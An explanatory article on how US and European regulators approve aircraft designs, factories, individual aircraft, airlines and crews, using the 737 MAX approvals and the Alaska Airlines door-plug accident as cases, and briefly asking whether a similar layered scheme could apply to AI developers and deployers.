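# Aircraft certification in layers, delegation to manufacturers, and what they offer AI regulation

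## The separate approvals behind an airline flight

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government regulator decides whether an aircraft, its manufacturer and the airline that flies it meet the law's safety standards. Regulators issue one certificate for the design and another to the manufacturer that builds aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own certificate, and so does the airline before it can sell seats. Pilots and mechanics also hold personal licences. Layered certification is a convenient name for this system of separate approvals, each with its own holder and conditions.

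In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation. Federal law authorizes the agency's head to issue certificates for aircraft types, production, airworthiness, air carriers, airports and "airmen" (pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers). In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs for the whole Union, while the member states' own authorities certify the individual aircraft on their registers and most of the airlines based in their countries.

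The layers accumulated over decades. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) traces American airworthiness standards to the Air Commerce Regulations of the 1920s and attributes their growth partly to steady public and congressional worry about air safety. Congress put many of the FAA's current certification powers into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and has amended them repeatedly since.

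### One 737 MAX, from application to passengers

Boeing applied in January 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX 8, a single-aisle jet with two engines. A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The MAX was a heavily changed version of an aircraft already in service, the 737 Next Generation, so the FAA issued an amended type certificate, which extends an existing approval to a new version. The FAA says the work took about five years. Amendments typically take three to five years, and entirely new types take five to nine.

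Boeing (2017) announced the certificate on 9 March 2017, after a test programme of just over a year with four airplanes, plus ground and laboratory testing. An applicant for such a certificate must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. According to the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations, the certificate includes the type design (the drawings, specifications, materials and processes), the operating limitations, a data sheet, and the regulations against which the FAA records compliance. Engines need their own type certificates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026), so approving an airliner's design requires more than one certificate.

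To keep producing an aircraft, a manufacturer needs both design approval and a production certificate, which the FAA's *Production Certificates* defines as approval to manufacture duplicates of an approved design. The FAA audits the manufacturer's organization, facilities and quality system, and tells it in writing what to correct. This work overlaps with the design review. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a manufacturer applies for both approvals in the opening phase, and the FAA starts reviewing the quality system before settling which rules the design must meet.

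A production limitation record, attached to the production certificate, lists every model the company may build. An established manufacturer such as Boeing keeps its existing certificate and adds new models to the record. On 3 August 2026, for instance, the FAA (2026) issued an amended type certificate for the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, together with an updated production limitation record. Boeing (2026) was still preparing the first deliveries.

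Each aircraft receives its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must issue the certificate when it finds that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and, after inspection, is in condition for safe operation. The registered owner applies for the certificate, but the manufacturer has to present an aircraft that matches the design. A production certificate holder that knowingly presents an aircraft that does not match the design faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft.

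The first MAX delivered to a customer needed approvals from a second country. Boeing handed it over in Seattle on 16 May 2017 to Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline in Indonesia's Lion Air Group. World of Aviation (2017) gave its registration as 9M-LRC, and 9M is Malaysia's prefix. FAA airworthiness certificates cover only aircraft on the US register, so the Malaysian authorities were responsible for this aircraft's certificate. They were also responsible for approving Malindo as an airline. The FAA would have handled both if an American carrier had taken the first delivery.

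An American carrier needs an operator certificate to carry passengers or cargo for hire. The U.S. Code directs the FAA to investigate whether the applicant is "properly and adequately" equipped and able to operate safely, and to list in the certificate the places and airways the carrier may use. Operations specifications contain the details, and the eCFR requires them for each kind of operation and each class and size of aircraft. An airline may operate only in geographical areas that its specifications authorize.

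The FAA also certifies people, including pilots, mechanics, repairmen and dispatchers (the ground staff who plan and release flights), according to its *Continued Operational Safety*. Pilots of complex aircraft may also need a type rating, an addition to the licence showing that they can fly a particular type. While the type certification of a new design is still under way, FAA specialists work out how many pilots it needs and what training they must have, according to the Congressional Research Service. A maintenance review board does the same for upkeep and repair. The personal licences are separate from the type certificate, but the design review affects what their holders have to learn.

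On 22 May 2017, Malindo flight 803 left Kuala Lumpur for Singapore. It was the first regular flight of a MAX 8, according to GE's *Wheels Up* (2017). Boeing had applied for the design approval more than five years before the flight and announced it just over ten weeks before.

The table below compares the US approvals. The FAA can amend, suspend or revoke any of them, and the last column lists the limits specific to each.

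| What the FAA approves | Who holds the approval | What it attests | How it can be limited or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (type certificate) | The designer, or a company that buys the certificate | The design meets the safety rules | Operating limitations form part of the certificate; it has no fixed expiry |
| Manufacturer (production certificate) | The manufacturer, which cannot transfer it | Copies will match the approved design | Covers only the models on the production limitation record |
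| One aircraft (airworthiness certificate) | The registered owner; it passes on with the aircraft | This aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate | Lapses if upkeep breaks the rules or the aircraft leaves the US register |
| Airline (operator certificate) | The airline | The company has the equipment and ability to operate safely | Operations specifications restrict areas, aircraft and kinds of flying |
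| Pilots, mechanics and others (airman certificates) | The individual | The person is qualified for the work | Ratings restrict what the person may do; the FAA can re-examine the holder |

Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of this checking to private individuals and companies, including manufacturers. Employees of a company such as Boeing can approve engineering work and issue airworthiness certificates on the agency's behalf, but they may not issue an original type certificate.

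### How one country's approval counts in another

Malindo's first MAX flight crossed a border, but Singapore did not need to certify the aircraft again because of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty that governments signed at Chicago on 7 December 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards under the treaty. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper that South Africa presented to ICAO's assembly, quotes the central provision, Article 33. It requires member states to recognize the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that an aircraft's country of registration has issued or accepted as valid, but only if that country's requirements equal or exceed the international minimum.

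Article 33 does not mention type certificates. Design approvals are handled through agreements between particular governments, and the importing regulator still issues its own certificate. Under the American rules in the eCFR, the FAA may issue a type certificate for a foreign product if the country responsible for the design certifies that the product has been "examined, tested, and found to meet" American requirements, or that country's own requirements plus whatever the FAA adds to reach an equivalent level of safety. The applicant must also supply technical data. An Airbus jet joining the US register therefore needs an FAA type certificate as well as EASA's, and a Boeing joining a European register needs EASA's as well as the FAA's. The importing authority can rely heavily on the other's work, which saves years of duplicate testing, but mistakes from a weak review in the country of design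 can then go uncorrected unless the importing authority checks for itself.

### Why the approvals are separate

An aircraft can be dangerous because its designers made a mistake, because a factory built it wrongly, or because an airline flies or maintains it badly. Evidence about one of these faults is little help in finding the others. Flight tests of a prototype can expose poor handling, but not bolts missing from the five-hundredth copy. An audit of the factory can find poor control of suppliers, but it will not reveal that an airline's crews lack the training to fly a well-designed, well-built aircraft safely.

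The rules on transfer and expiry follow the same logic. A type certificate has no expiry date because a design does not wear out, and its holder can sell it or license it to another manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can even outlast the company that created it. Because an individual aircraft does wear out, its airworthiness certificate stays in force only while its maintenance follows the rules. A production certificate cannot be transferred, which makes sense because it is tied to a particular organization's managers, procedures and suppliers, and a buyer might keep none of these.

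Separate certificates also let the regulator target its penalties. The U.S. Code allows the FAA to amend, modify, suspend or revoke "any part of a certificate" when safety and the public interest require it. If the agency suspends a production certificate, aircraft the manufacturer has already delivered can keep flying. If it revokes an airline's operator certificate, the airline's aircraft keep their own certificates, and another carrier can lease them. A regulator with only one all-purpose approval would have to choose between shutting down everything and doing nothing, and would probably hesitate longer.

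Holders can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that also investigates accidents. An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold, and the board has 60 days to decide. In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to dispute that an emergency exists, and the board must rule on that dispute within five days of receiving it.

The approvals are independent mostly in one direction. Problems at an airline don't affect the design approval, but the approvals below it depend on the design. A manufacturer needs a current type certificate, or rights under one, to be eligible for a production certificate, and an aircraft must conform to the approved type to get an airworthiness certificate. Regulators therefore have good reason to prefer a narrower response to design faults in service than withdrawing the type certificate. They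 can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying aircraft of a given type. When the FAA finds that only a design change will fix the fault, the type certificate holder must submit one on request and, once the agency approves it, make the details available to operators.

The later approvals also don't double-check the earlier ones. An inspector who compares a new aircraft with its approved drawings confirms that the factory followed them, including any mistakes they contain. The holder of a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA keeps the right to inspect the aircraft for conformity. A correctly built MAX, for example, carried the same flawed flight-control software that pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. Although there are four certificates, most design errors have only one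 good chance of being caught, at the type certificate. After that, the system depends on pilots, airlines and investigators noticing trouble in service.

Similarly, an AI developer trains a model, and a deployer, often a different firm, uses it in a product or service. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might pass every safety test while its developer controls later versions poorly, or while a deployer uses it for work that nobody tested it on. Could regulators approve AI models, developers and deployers separately, as they do aircraft, manufacturers and airlines, and would each approval catch a fault that the others miss?

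## How an aircraft design is approved

An applicant may spend years gathering the evidence for a type certificate. The FAA divides certification into seven phases, five of which mainly concern the design: opening the project, choosing the rules that apply, planning how to prove the design meets them, testing, and making the final decision. The other two concern the factory.

### From application to certificate

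Anyone may apply for a type certificate. The process starts with a briefing, in which the applicant introduces the proposed aircraft and its systems to the FAA. According to the eCFR, the formal application then needs only a form, a three-view drawing and whatever basic data exist at that stage. The FAA reviews the application, assigns a project manager and makes a first estimate of the risks. The drawing may change many times afterwards, but a new design normally has to meet the rules in force on the date of the application. If the rules were not fixed at that date, a manufacturer might have to redesign a half-built aircraft whenever the FAA amended one.

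For an airliner, the freeze lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period. An applicant that runs over can apply again under the current rules, or extend the old application and choose a new freeze date no more than five years before the certificate is issued. For example, if a company applied in January 2020 and the FAA issued the certificate in January 2027, the design would have to meet the rules in force in January 2022 or later.

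The FAA next sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. For an airliner, most of them come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The existing rules rarely fit a new aircraft exactly. If a design has a "novel or unusual" feature that they don't adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition, an extra rule for that design that must provide the same level of safety as the existing ones. The FAA can also grant an exemption from a rule. If a design doesn't literally comply with a rule but has other features that compensate, the FAA can record an equivalent level of safety finding.

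Electric air taxis show why the FAA needs this flexibility. They take off vertically, run on batteries and rely on advanced automation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA is making their developers meet special conditions before it approves their designs. Flight-control technology on airliners also advanced faster than the written rules, and for years the FAA addressed what the rules didn't cover one project at a time.

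The FAA and the applicant work through such questions in issue papers. Each paper sets out a technical or legal problem and both sides' positions, and stays open until they settle it. It doesn't change the law, but it often determines what evidence the agency will accept. The procedure depends on the applicant being candid, since the FAA can't write a special condition for a feature it doesn't know about or doesn't recognize as new.

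The applicant then drafts certification plans, which state how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA's manual for type certification, *Order 8110.4C* (2005), made it compulsory to share these plans with the agency, which the previous edition had only "strongly recommended". The FAA has to judge the proposed methods and set criteria for accepting the results. If the two sides agree on a pass mark before the test, it is harder for the manufacturer to argue afterwards that a poor result was good enough.

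Before official testing, inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings, because testing the wrong part proves nothing about the design. The FAA then issues a Type Inspection Authorization and oversees the flight tests. The manual uses "flight test" broadly enough to include a pilot judging the cockpit lighting in a darkened hangar, though not an engineer making the same judgement.

The law separates the applicant's showing of compliance from the FAA's finding of compliance. The applicant must give the FAA the means by which it showed compliance and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA must check the design against the rules and also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so it can refuse an unsafe design even if the design satisfies every written rule. FAA engineers don't repeat every calculation, and employees of the manufacturer make many of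 the findings on the agency's behalf. The manual treats certainty that a product complies as a matter of degree, which it calls the "level of certitude".

The type certification board, the FAA managers who oversee the project, holds a final meeting before the FAA issues the type certificate. The FAA can issue a provisional type certificate, with limits on time and use, when the applicant has finished its tests and analyses but the FAA has not finished its findings.

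### The system safety assessment

Section 25.1309 of the regulations applies to nearly all of an airliner's equipment and systems. It requires manufacturers to make a failure less likely the worse its consequences would be. They usually show compliance through a system safety assessment, a structured search for what could go wrong and how often. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, explains one acceptable way to do this, and manufacturers may propose others.

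Engineers start the assessment by listing the functions of the aircraft and its systems, and asking what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. This produces a list of failure conditions, such as the loss of all airspeed displays. Several combinations of broken parts may lead to the same condition. The engineers then classify each condition by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else.

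Engineers then build a fault tree, starting from the failure condition and tracing back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They also carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they assume that a part or function fails and trace the consequences upwards through the system. Using failure rates for the parts, they can estimate how often the condition would occur and compare that estimate with the limit for its class.

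The table gives the limits for one failure condition. Its last column is based on an assumed fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for an annual total of 15 million hours.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Expected events a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 |
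| Major | Significantly smaller margins; distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 150 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 0.015 |

A fifth class covers failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, and has no limit. The FAA doesn't ask for a calculation for minor conditions. One catastrophic condition at its limit would occur 0.015 times a year across the whole fleet, or about once in 67 years. If the design had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have about 1.5 catastrophes a year.

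How much proof the FAA expects also depends on the class. For a major condition in a familiar system, a design review and a good service record are usually enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis, with numbers as well as engineering judgement. The FAA calls the classification itself "necessarily qualitative", yet moving a condition down one class allows it to happen a hundred times as often and may also reduce the scrutiny. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would react correctly and quickly.

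Flight testing can't confirm probabilities this small. The test programme for the 737 MAX-10, the largest version of the MAX, included more than 2,000 flight hours (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). If a particular failure never occurs in 2,000 hours, engineers can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 700 hours. To show a rate of one in a billion directly, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take the 5,000-aircraft fleet 200 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

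The designer must also assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA accepts a few exceptions for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, but it doesn't let applicants use probabilities to make that case. The one-in-a-billion allowance therefore applies mostly to combinations of failures.

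A combination of failures is most dangerous when nobody notices the first one. A backup valve might stay stuck for months, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. Engineers call an unnoticed failure like this latent. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised section 25.1309, acknowledged that earlier regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft exposed to such a combination. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and to limit the risk from the rest.

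One accepted limit is a one in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is present. If the valve fails once in 100,000 hours, somebody has to check it at least every 100 hours. The other part can then be allowed to fail about once in a million hours, because a thousandth of a millionth is a billionth. In 2010, an advisory group recommended consistent criteria for hidden failures to the FAA. EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024.

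### Where one in a billion came from

The figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. According to the FAA, in the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that for Concorde, all such hazards together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

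That total was hard to use, because a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard before knowing whether any one of them was acceptable. The British therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the one in ten million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in an advisory circular of September 1982, and the numbers have not changed since.

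The one-in-a-billion figure rests on an accident rate from the early jet age, a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA argues that aircraft designed using such figures, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. That seems fair, but it supports the whole method more than the number. The agency also warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

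A limit per flight hour also does not adjust for fleet size. Airlines operated only fourteen Concordes, and together these would fly far fewer than the ten million hours in which the limit allowed one severe accident. In a fleet of 5,000 airliners, the same rate gives the 1.5 catastrophes a year in the example above. The public would not accept that, and real fleets do far better, presumably because most failure conditions occur much less often than the limit allows.

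The FAA's written definition is stricter than its numerical limit. It defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. The example fleet would fly 375 million hours over 25 years, so a single condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 31% chance of happening at least once. The FAA may also accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because failure data are rarely precise.

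### What the numbers leave out

The arithmetic works best for parts that break at random and at a known rate, and badly when one event can disable several parts. In the earlier example, two independent parts failed together once in ten billion hours. Suppose instead that each part is just as reliable, but one in every 100 failures of the first also takes out the second. Both would then fail together about once in ten million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophe.

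Engineers call these common cause failures. The FAA's examples include a fire, a leaking fluid, the loss of a power supply, a maintenance mistake and a faulty sensor that sends data to several systems. Applicants look for such failures by examining each zone of the aircraft, studying outside threats such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and checking whether supposedly separate systems share a weakness. If an applicant can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies. This precaution is sensible, but it only helps with links that somebody has thought to look for.

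Crew errors are even harder to quantify, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to them. If the warning is recognizable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly, which in effect leaves out the chance of a mistake. This can make a dangerous failure look mild, and the final probability doesn't show how much it depends on a startled crew reacting quickly.

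The 2024 circular is meant to make such assumptions easier to check. Applicants should verify that the warning appears, that crews will recognize it and that they can respond in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. They should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. Congress had told the FAA in 2020 to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. The analysis does not cover deliberate harm, because the circular's definition of outside events excludes sabotage.

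Software doesn't fit the arithmetic either, because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight but does nothing until the right inputs arrive, and then it may have the same effect in every copy. Two identical computers protect an aircraft against a broken circuit, but not against a mistake in the program they both run.

### Software assurance levels

A manufacturer also cannot test every situation that complex software might encounter. A program with 100 on/off inputs has more than 10³⁰ possible input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined way of specifying, writing and checking a system so that engineers find the errors before it flies. This work has to be more rigorous when the possible consequences of an error are more severe.

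For software, the usual guideline is DO-178C, which the American standards organization RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels that correspond to the failure classes. Level A is for software whose malfunction could cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, B 69, C 62, D 26 and E none. At higher levels, someone other than the author must also carry out more of the checks.

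Developers must trace each requirement through to the code and the tests, so that reviewers can spot requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. They must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test in which the alarm sounds is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A, the tests must show that height and landing gear position can each change the outcome independently, which takes at least three tests.

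Level A software is developed with great care, but meeting the standard doesn't show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A program can also meet the software objectives by perfectly carrying out the wrong behaviour, if that is what engineers specified. Guidance for whole systems therefore includes checking that the requirements are complete and correct, which is much harder to measure than whether a test ran a line of code.

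### How a changed design keeps old rules

Manufacturers more often modify an existing airliner than design a new one. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. A company needs a new type certificate only if the FAA finds the changes so extensive that it must investigate nearly the whole design again.

Any lesser change comes under the changed product rule, section 21.101 of the regulations. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. If a manufacturer fits larger engines, for example, the mountings, wing loads and flight controls might all count as affected areas, but an unchanged passenger door could remain under the rules of the original certificate.

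Under the exceptions, the applicant may use earlier rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Even when a change is significant, earlier rules may apply to an affected area if the FAA finds that the newer ones would add little safety or would be impractical. The agency must also consider earlier design changes alongside the new one, which should stop a manufacturer from remaking an aircraft through a long series of small changes.

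An earlier version of the rule, in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let applicants choose between the rules in the original certificate and the current ones. The FAA made current rules the starting point in 2000. In 2012 it narrowed the wording from the "changed product" to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explained that the aim had always been to assess the change and its effects, not to make applicants certify the entire product again.

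There is a good case for not recertifying the unchanged parts of an aircraft when its design is modified. Decades of safe flying are better evidence about an old door than a new analysis. If every improvement meant certifying the whole aircraft again, manufacturers would have a reason to leave old designs as they were. The risk is in deciding which areas a change affects. A new engine can alter how an aircraft handles, and a new system can change what pilots must notice and do, even if their instruments look the same. The applicant usually knows the most about these effects, but it also saves the most money if few areas are counted as affected.

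After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent study of the practice. Broderick's *Mitre Urges More Safety Focus In Derivative Evaluations* reports that MITRE, a non-profit research organization, advised the FAA to keep approving derivatives but to do more to identify the newer rules that are critical to safety. Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reports that MITRE saw "no clear safety benefit" in refusing amendments after a set number of years. Identifying the critical newer rules seems a better remedy than a time limit, because a certificate's age is a poor guide to which of its old rules are now dangerous.

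### How long approval takes now

Amendments typically take three to five years, but the latest two versions of the MAX took much longer. The FAA approved the MAX-7 on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It also required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system. At least part of the delay went into fixing a real hazard. The engine inlet could overheat and weaken the structure around it, so the FAA required a new engine anti-ice system.

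The MAX-10 followed on 20 October 2026. Boeing introduced it at the Paris air show in 2017 and in its 2020 annual report still expected the first delivery in 2023, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing now expects deliveries to start in 2027. Ryan describes the MAX-10 as the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020 after the crashes. The law added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots respond.

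The MAX-10 has an improved system for measuring angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its approval also set deadlines for other 737s. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft already in service. An approved design normally stays under the rules it was first approved under, but the government made an exception here to address a known danger.

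Regulators now face political pressure to certify aircraft faster. On 30 September 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked "can we move faster?" and warned that the United States could fall behind China (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). By then, Boeing's 777X was more than five years behind its original schedule.

On 26 June 2026, the FAA proposed changes to Part 25 that would write frequently used exemptions and special conditions into the general rules, so that engineers don't have to negotiate them again for each project. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026) describes the proposal as "deregulatory and relieving" and predicts lower costs and shorter approvals with at least the same level of safety. Comments closed on 24 September after an extension, and by 1 October the agency had given no date for a final rule.

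Turning settled answers into general rules is sensible and can leave specialists more time for new features. Many of the changes listed in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) concern cabins, including exit lighting, lavatory fire protection, medical stretchers and oxygen outlets. Others would stop pilots from moving propeller or reverse-thrust controls into dangerous positions in flight. These revisions might save a lot of paperwork, but they would probably have done little to shorten the FAA's work on the MAX-7's flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts.

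## How factories and individual aircraft are approved

Boeing builds several hundred 737s a year from one approved design, and any of the thousands of people involved can make a mistake that leaves an aircraft different from that design. The production certificate and the airworthiness certificate are meant to guard against such mistakes.

### What a production certificate requires

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets the conditions for approving factories and individual aircraft. An applicant for a production certificate must describe its quality system in writing. The FAA's *Quality system* (2013) requires that system to ensure that every product and part matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA's *Issuance* (2014) also requires the manufacturer to let the FAA inspect its factory, technical data and aircraft, and witness tests at its suppliers.

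The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's quality system after a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in January 2024. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) lists 15 elements such a system must cover. Some make sure workers build from current, approved drawings and instructions. Others deal with measuring equipment, storage, internal audits and reports of problems with aircraft in service.

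Supplier control is one of the harder elements, because much of the work happens in other companies' factories. The FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines a supplier as anyone "at any tier in the supply chain", so Boeing is responsible for its suppliers' suppliers too. In 2023, Spirit AeroSystems, then an independent company, supplied Boeing's 737 fuselages from Wichita, Kansas. The FAA carried out 16 audits at Spirit's plants in the year to September 2023 to test Boeing's control over Spirit, not to audit Spirit itself.

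Every factory produces some faulty work, so many of the rules cover how to handle it. When Boeing's staff find a fault, they open a nonconformance record in the factory's computer system, and a linked order gives mechanics instructions for correcting it. The stage of assembly where they found the fault stays open until somebody clears the record. A separate form, the removal record, covers work that disturbs a part after inspectors have accepted it. It cancels the earlier acceptance, lists the steps for restoring the part and requires new signatures, including a final one from quality assurance. Boeing keeps its production records for the life of the aircraft plus ten years.

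The approval depends on where a company builds its aircraft, as well as on which models it builds. From 1970 Boeing assembled the 737 only at Renton, Washington. It has since set up another line at Everett, about 40 miles away, in a building once used to produce larger jets. In November 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the 737 was now on Boeing's production certificate for Everett. Although Boeing had been building the 737 elsewhere for more than fifty years, it still had to get through the final stages of an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line.

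### How each aircraft gets its certificate

An aircraft goes through its last official check before delivery to get an airworthiness certificate. An FAA employee or a company employee acting for the agency does this check. According to the FAA, it includes inspecting the aircraft and reviewing its certification data, and a company inspector must document the results and send the file to the agency.

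By this stage, panels, insulation and seats hide much of the structure. If the manufacturer has a production certificate, the inspector can rely on the factory's records for the hidden parts. Without one, the FAA must inspect each aircraft and check that it conforms to the design.

A prototype can't get a standard airworthiness certificate because there is no approved design for it to match, but the manufacturer has to fly it to get the design approved. Part 21 therefore provides for an experimental certificate, which allows flights for a stated purpose, such as research and development, showing that a design complies with the rules, training crews or demonstrating an aircraft to possible buyers.

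The operator of an experimental aircraft may not carry people or cargo for hire. The aircraft must normally avoid densely populated areas and busy airways, and a new one must stay inside an assigned test area until the operator has shown that it is controllable. The pilot must also tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental. These conditions limit the higher risk to a small number of people who know about it. The FAA also supervises experimental certificates more closely than standard ones. An authorized unit inside a company can issue a standard airworthiness certificate itself, but it needs the FAA's written approval before it issues an experimental one.

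### A door plug without its bolts

The 737-9, a version of the MAX, has an opening for an emergency exit on each side behind the wing. In seating layouts that don't require the exit, a plug fills the opening. The plug is a panel about 74 centimetres wide and 150 high that looks like ordinary wall from inside the cabin. Twelve fittings on the plug press against matching fittings on the fuselage, so cabin pressure can't push it straight out. Four bolts stop it from sliding up. To open it, mechanics remove the bolts, slide the plug up until the fittings clear each other, and tilt it outwards.

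Spirit fitted one of these plugs in Wichita, with all four bolts, and the fuselage reached Renton on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug and opened a nonconformance record. On 6 September a contract mechanic working for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors noted that they were "just painted over". Spirit said later that the mechanic had confused two aircraft. It then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected that too, so the quality system was working up to this point.

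Replacing the rivets required opening the plug. On 17 September, an entry in the factory's tracking tool included a warning that staff would have to write a removal record first. The only member of the door team with the experience to do the job was on leave for the next two days. By the morning of 18 September, somebody had opened the plug without a removal record. It was closed on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph that Boeing employees texted each other that evening shows the closed plug without bolts in the three visible places.

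On 20 September, when wall panels already covered the plug, an inspector signed off the stage of assembly that included the rivet repair. She told investigators that she had checked the signatures for the earlier steps but had not looked at the aircraft.

Alaska Airlines took delivery on 31 October. Over 154 flights, vibration and flexing gradually moved the plug upwards by fractions of an inch. On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, the plug came off at 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The two seats closest to the hole happened to be empty. Investigators said that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident (Michigan Public, 2025). None of the factory staff who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

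Because the removal record was missing, whoever closed the plug wasn't told to refit the bolts, and no inspector was required to check the result. In an aircraft's design, losing two safeguards to a single omission would count as a common cause failure, which the manufacturer would have to look for, but Part 21 doesn't require a similar check of factory procedures.

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s for inspection. None of the other aircraft the airlines inspected was missing these bolts, so this particular mistake was probably rare.

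### What the NTSB found

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that factory workers needed to follow the removal process. The written instruction for removals was more than 50 pages long and contained more about when a record was not needed than about when it was. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. A Boeing executive told investigators that the company had added text whenever workers failed to follow the instruction, which made it steadily more complicated.

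Training did not make up for this. Members of the door team learned from experienced colleagues, without a list of tasks to master or a record of what they had practised. That can work for jobs done on every aircraft, but workers rarely opened a plug. Boeing had also lost many experienced employees after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, and then hired quickly. The head of the 737 programme said in an interview that the share of the workforce with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% over a decade. Boeing never formally assessed the risks of that change. Its safety management system, which was voluntary at the time, was not fully in place on the 737 line.

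Boeing has paperwork for 62 earlier occasions when workers opened or removed a plug, on 28 aircraft, but there may have been others that nobody recorded. Michael Graham, a member of the board, wrote that he was sceptical that Boeing's systems could have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented the removal and refitted the bolts.

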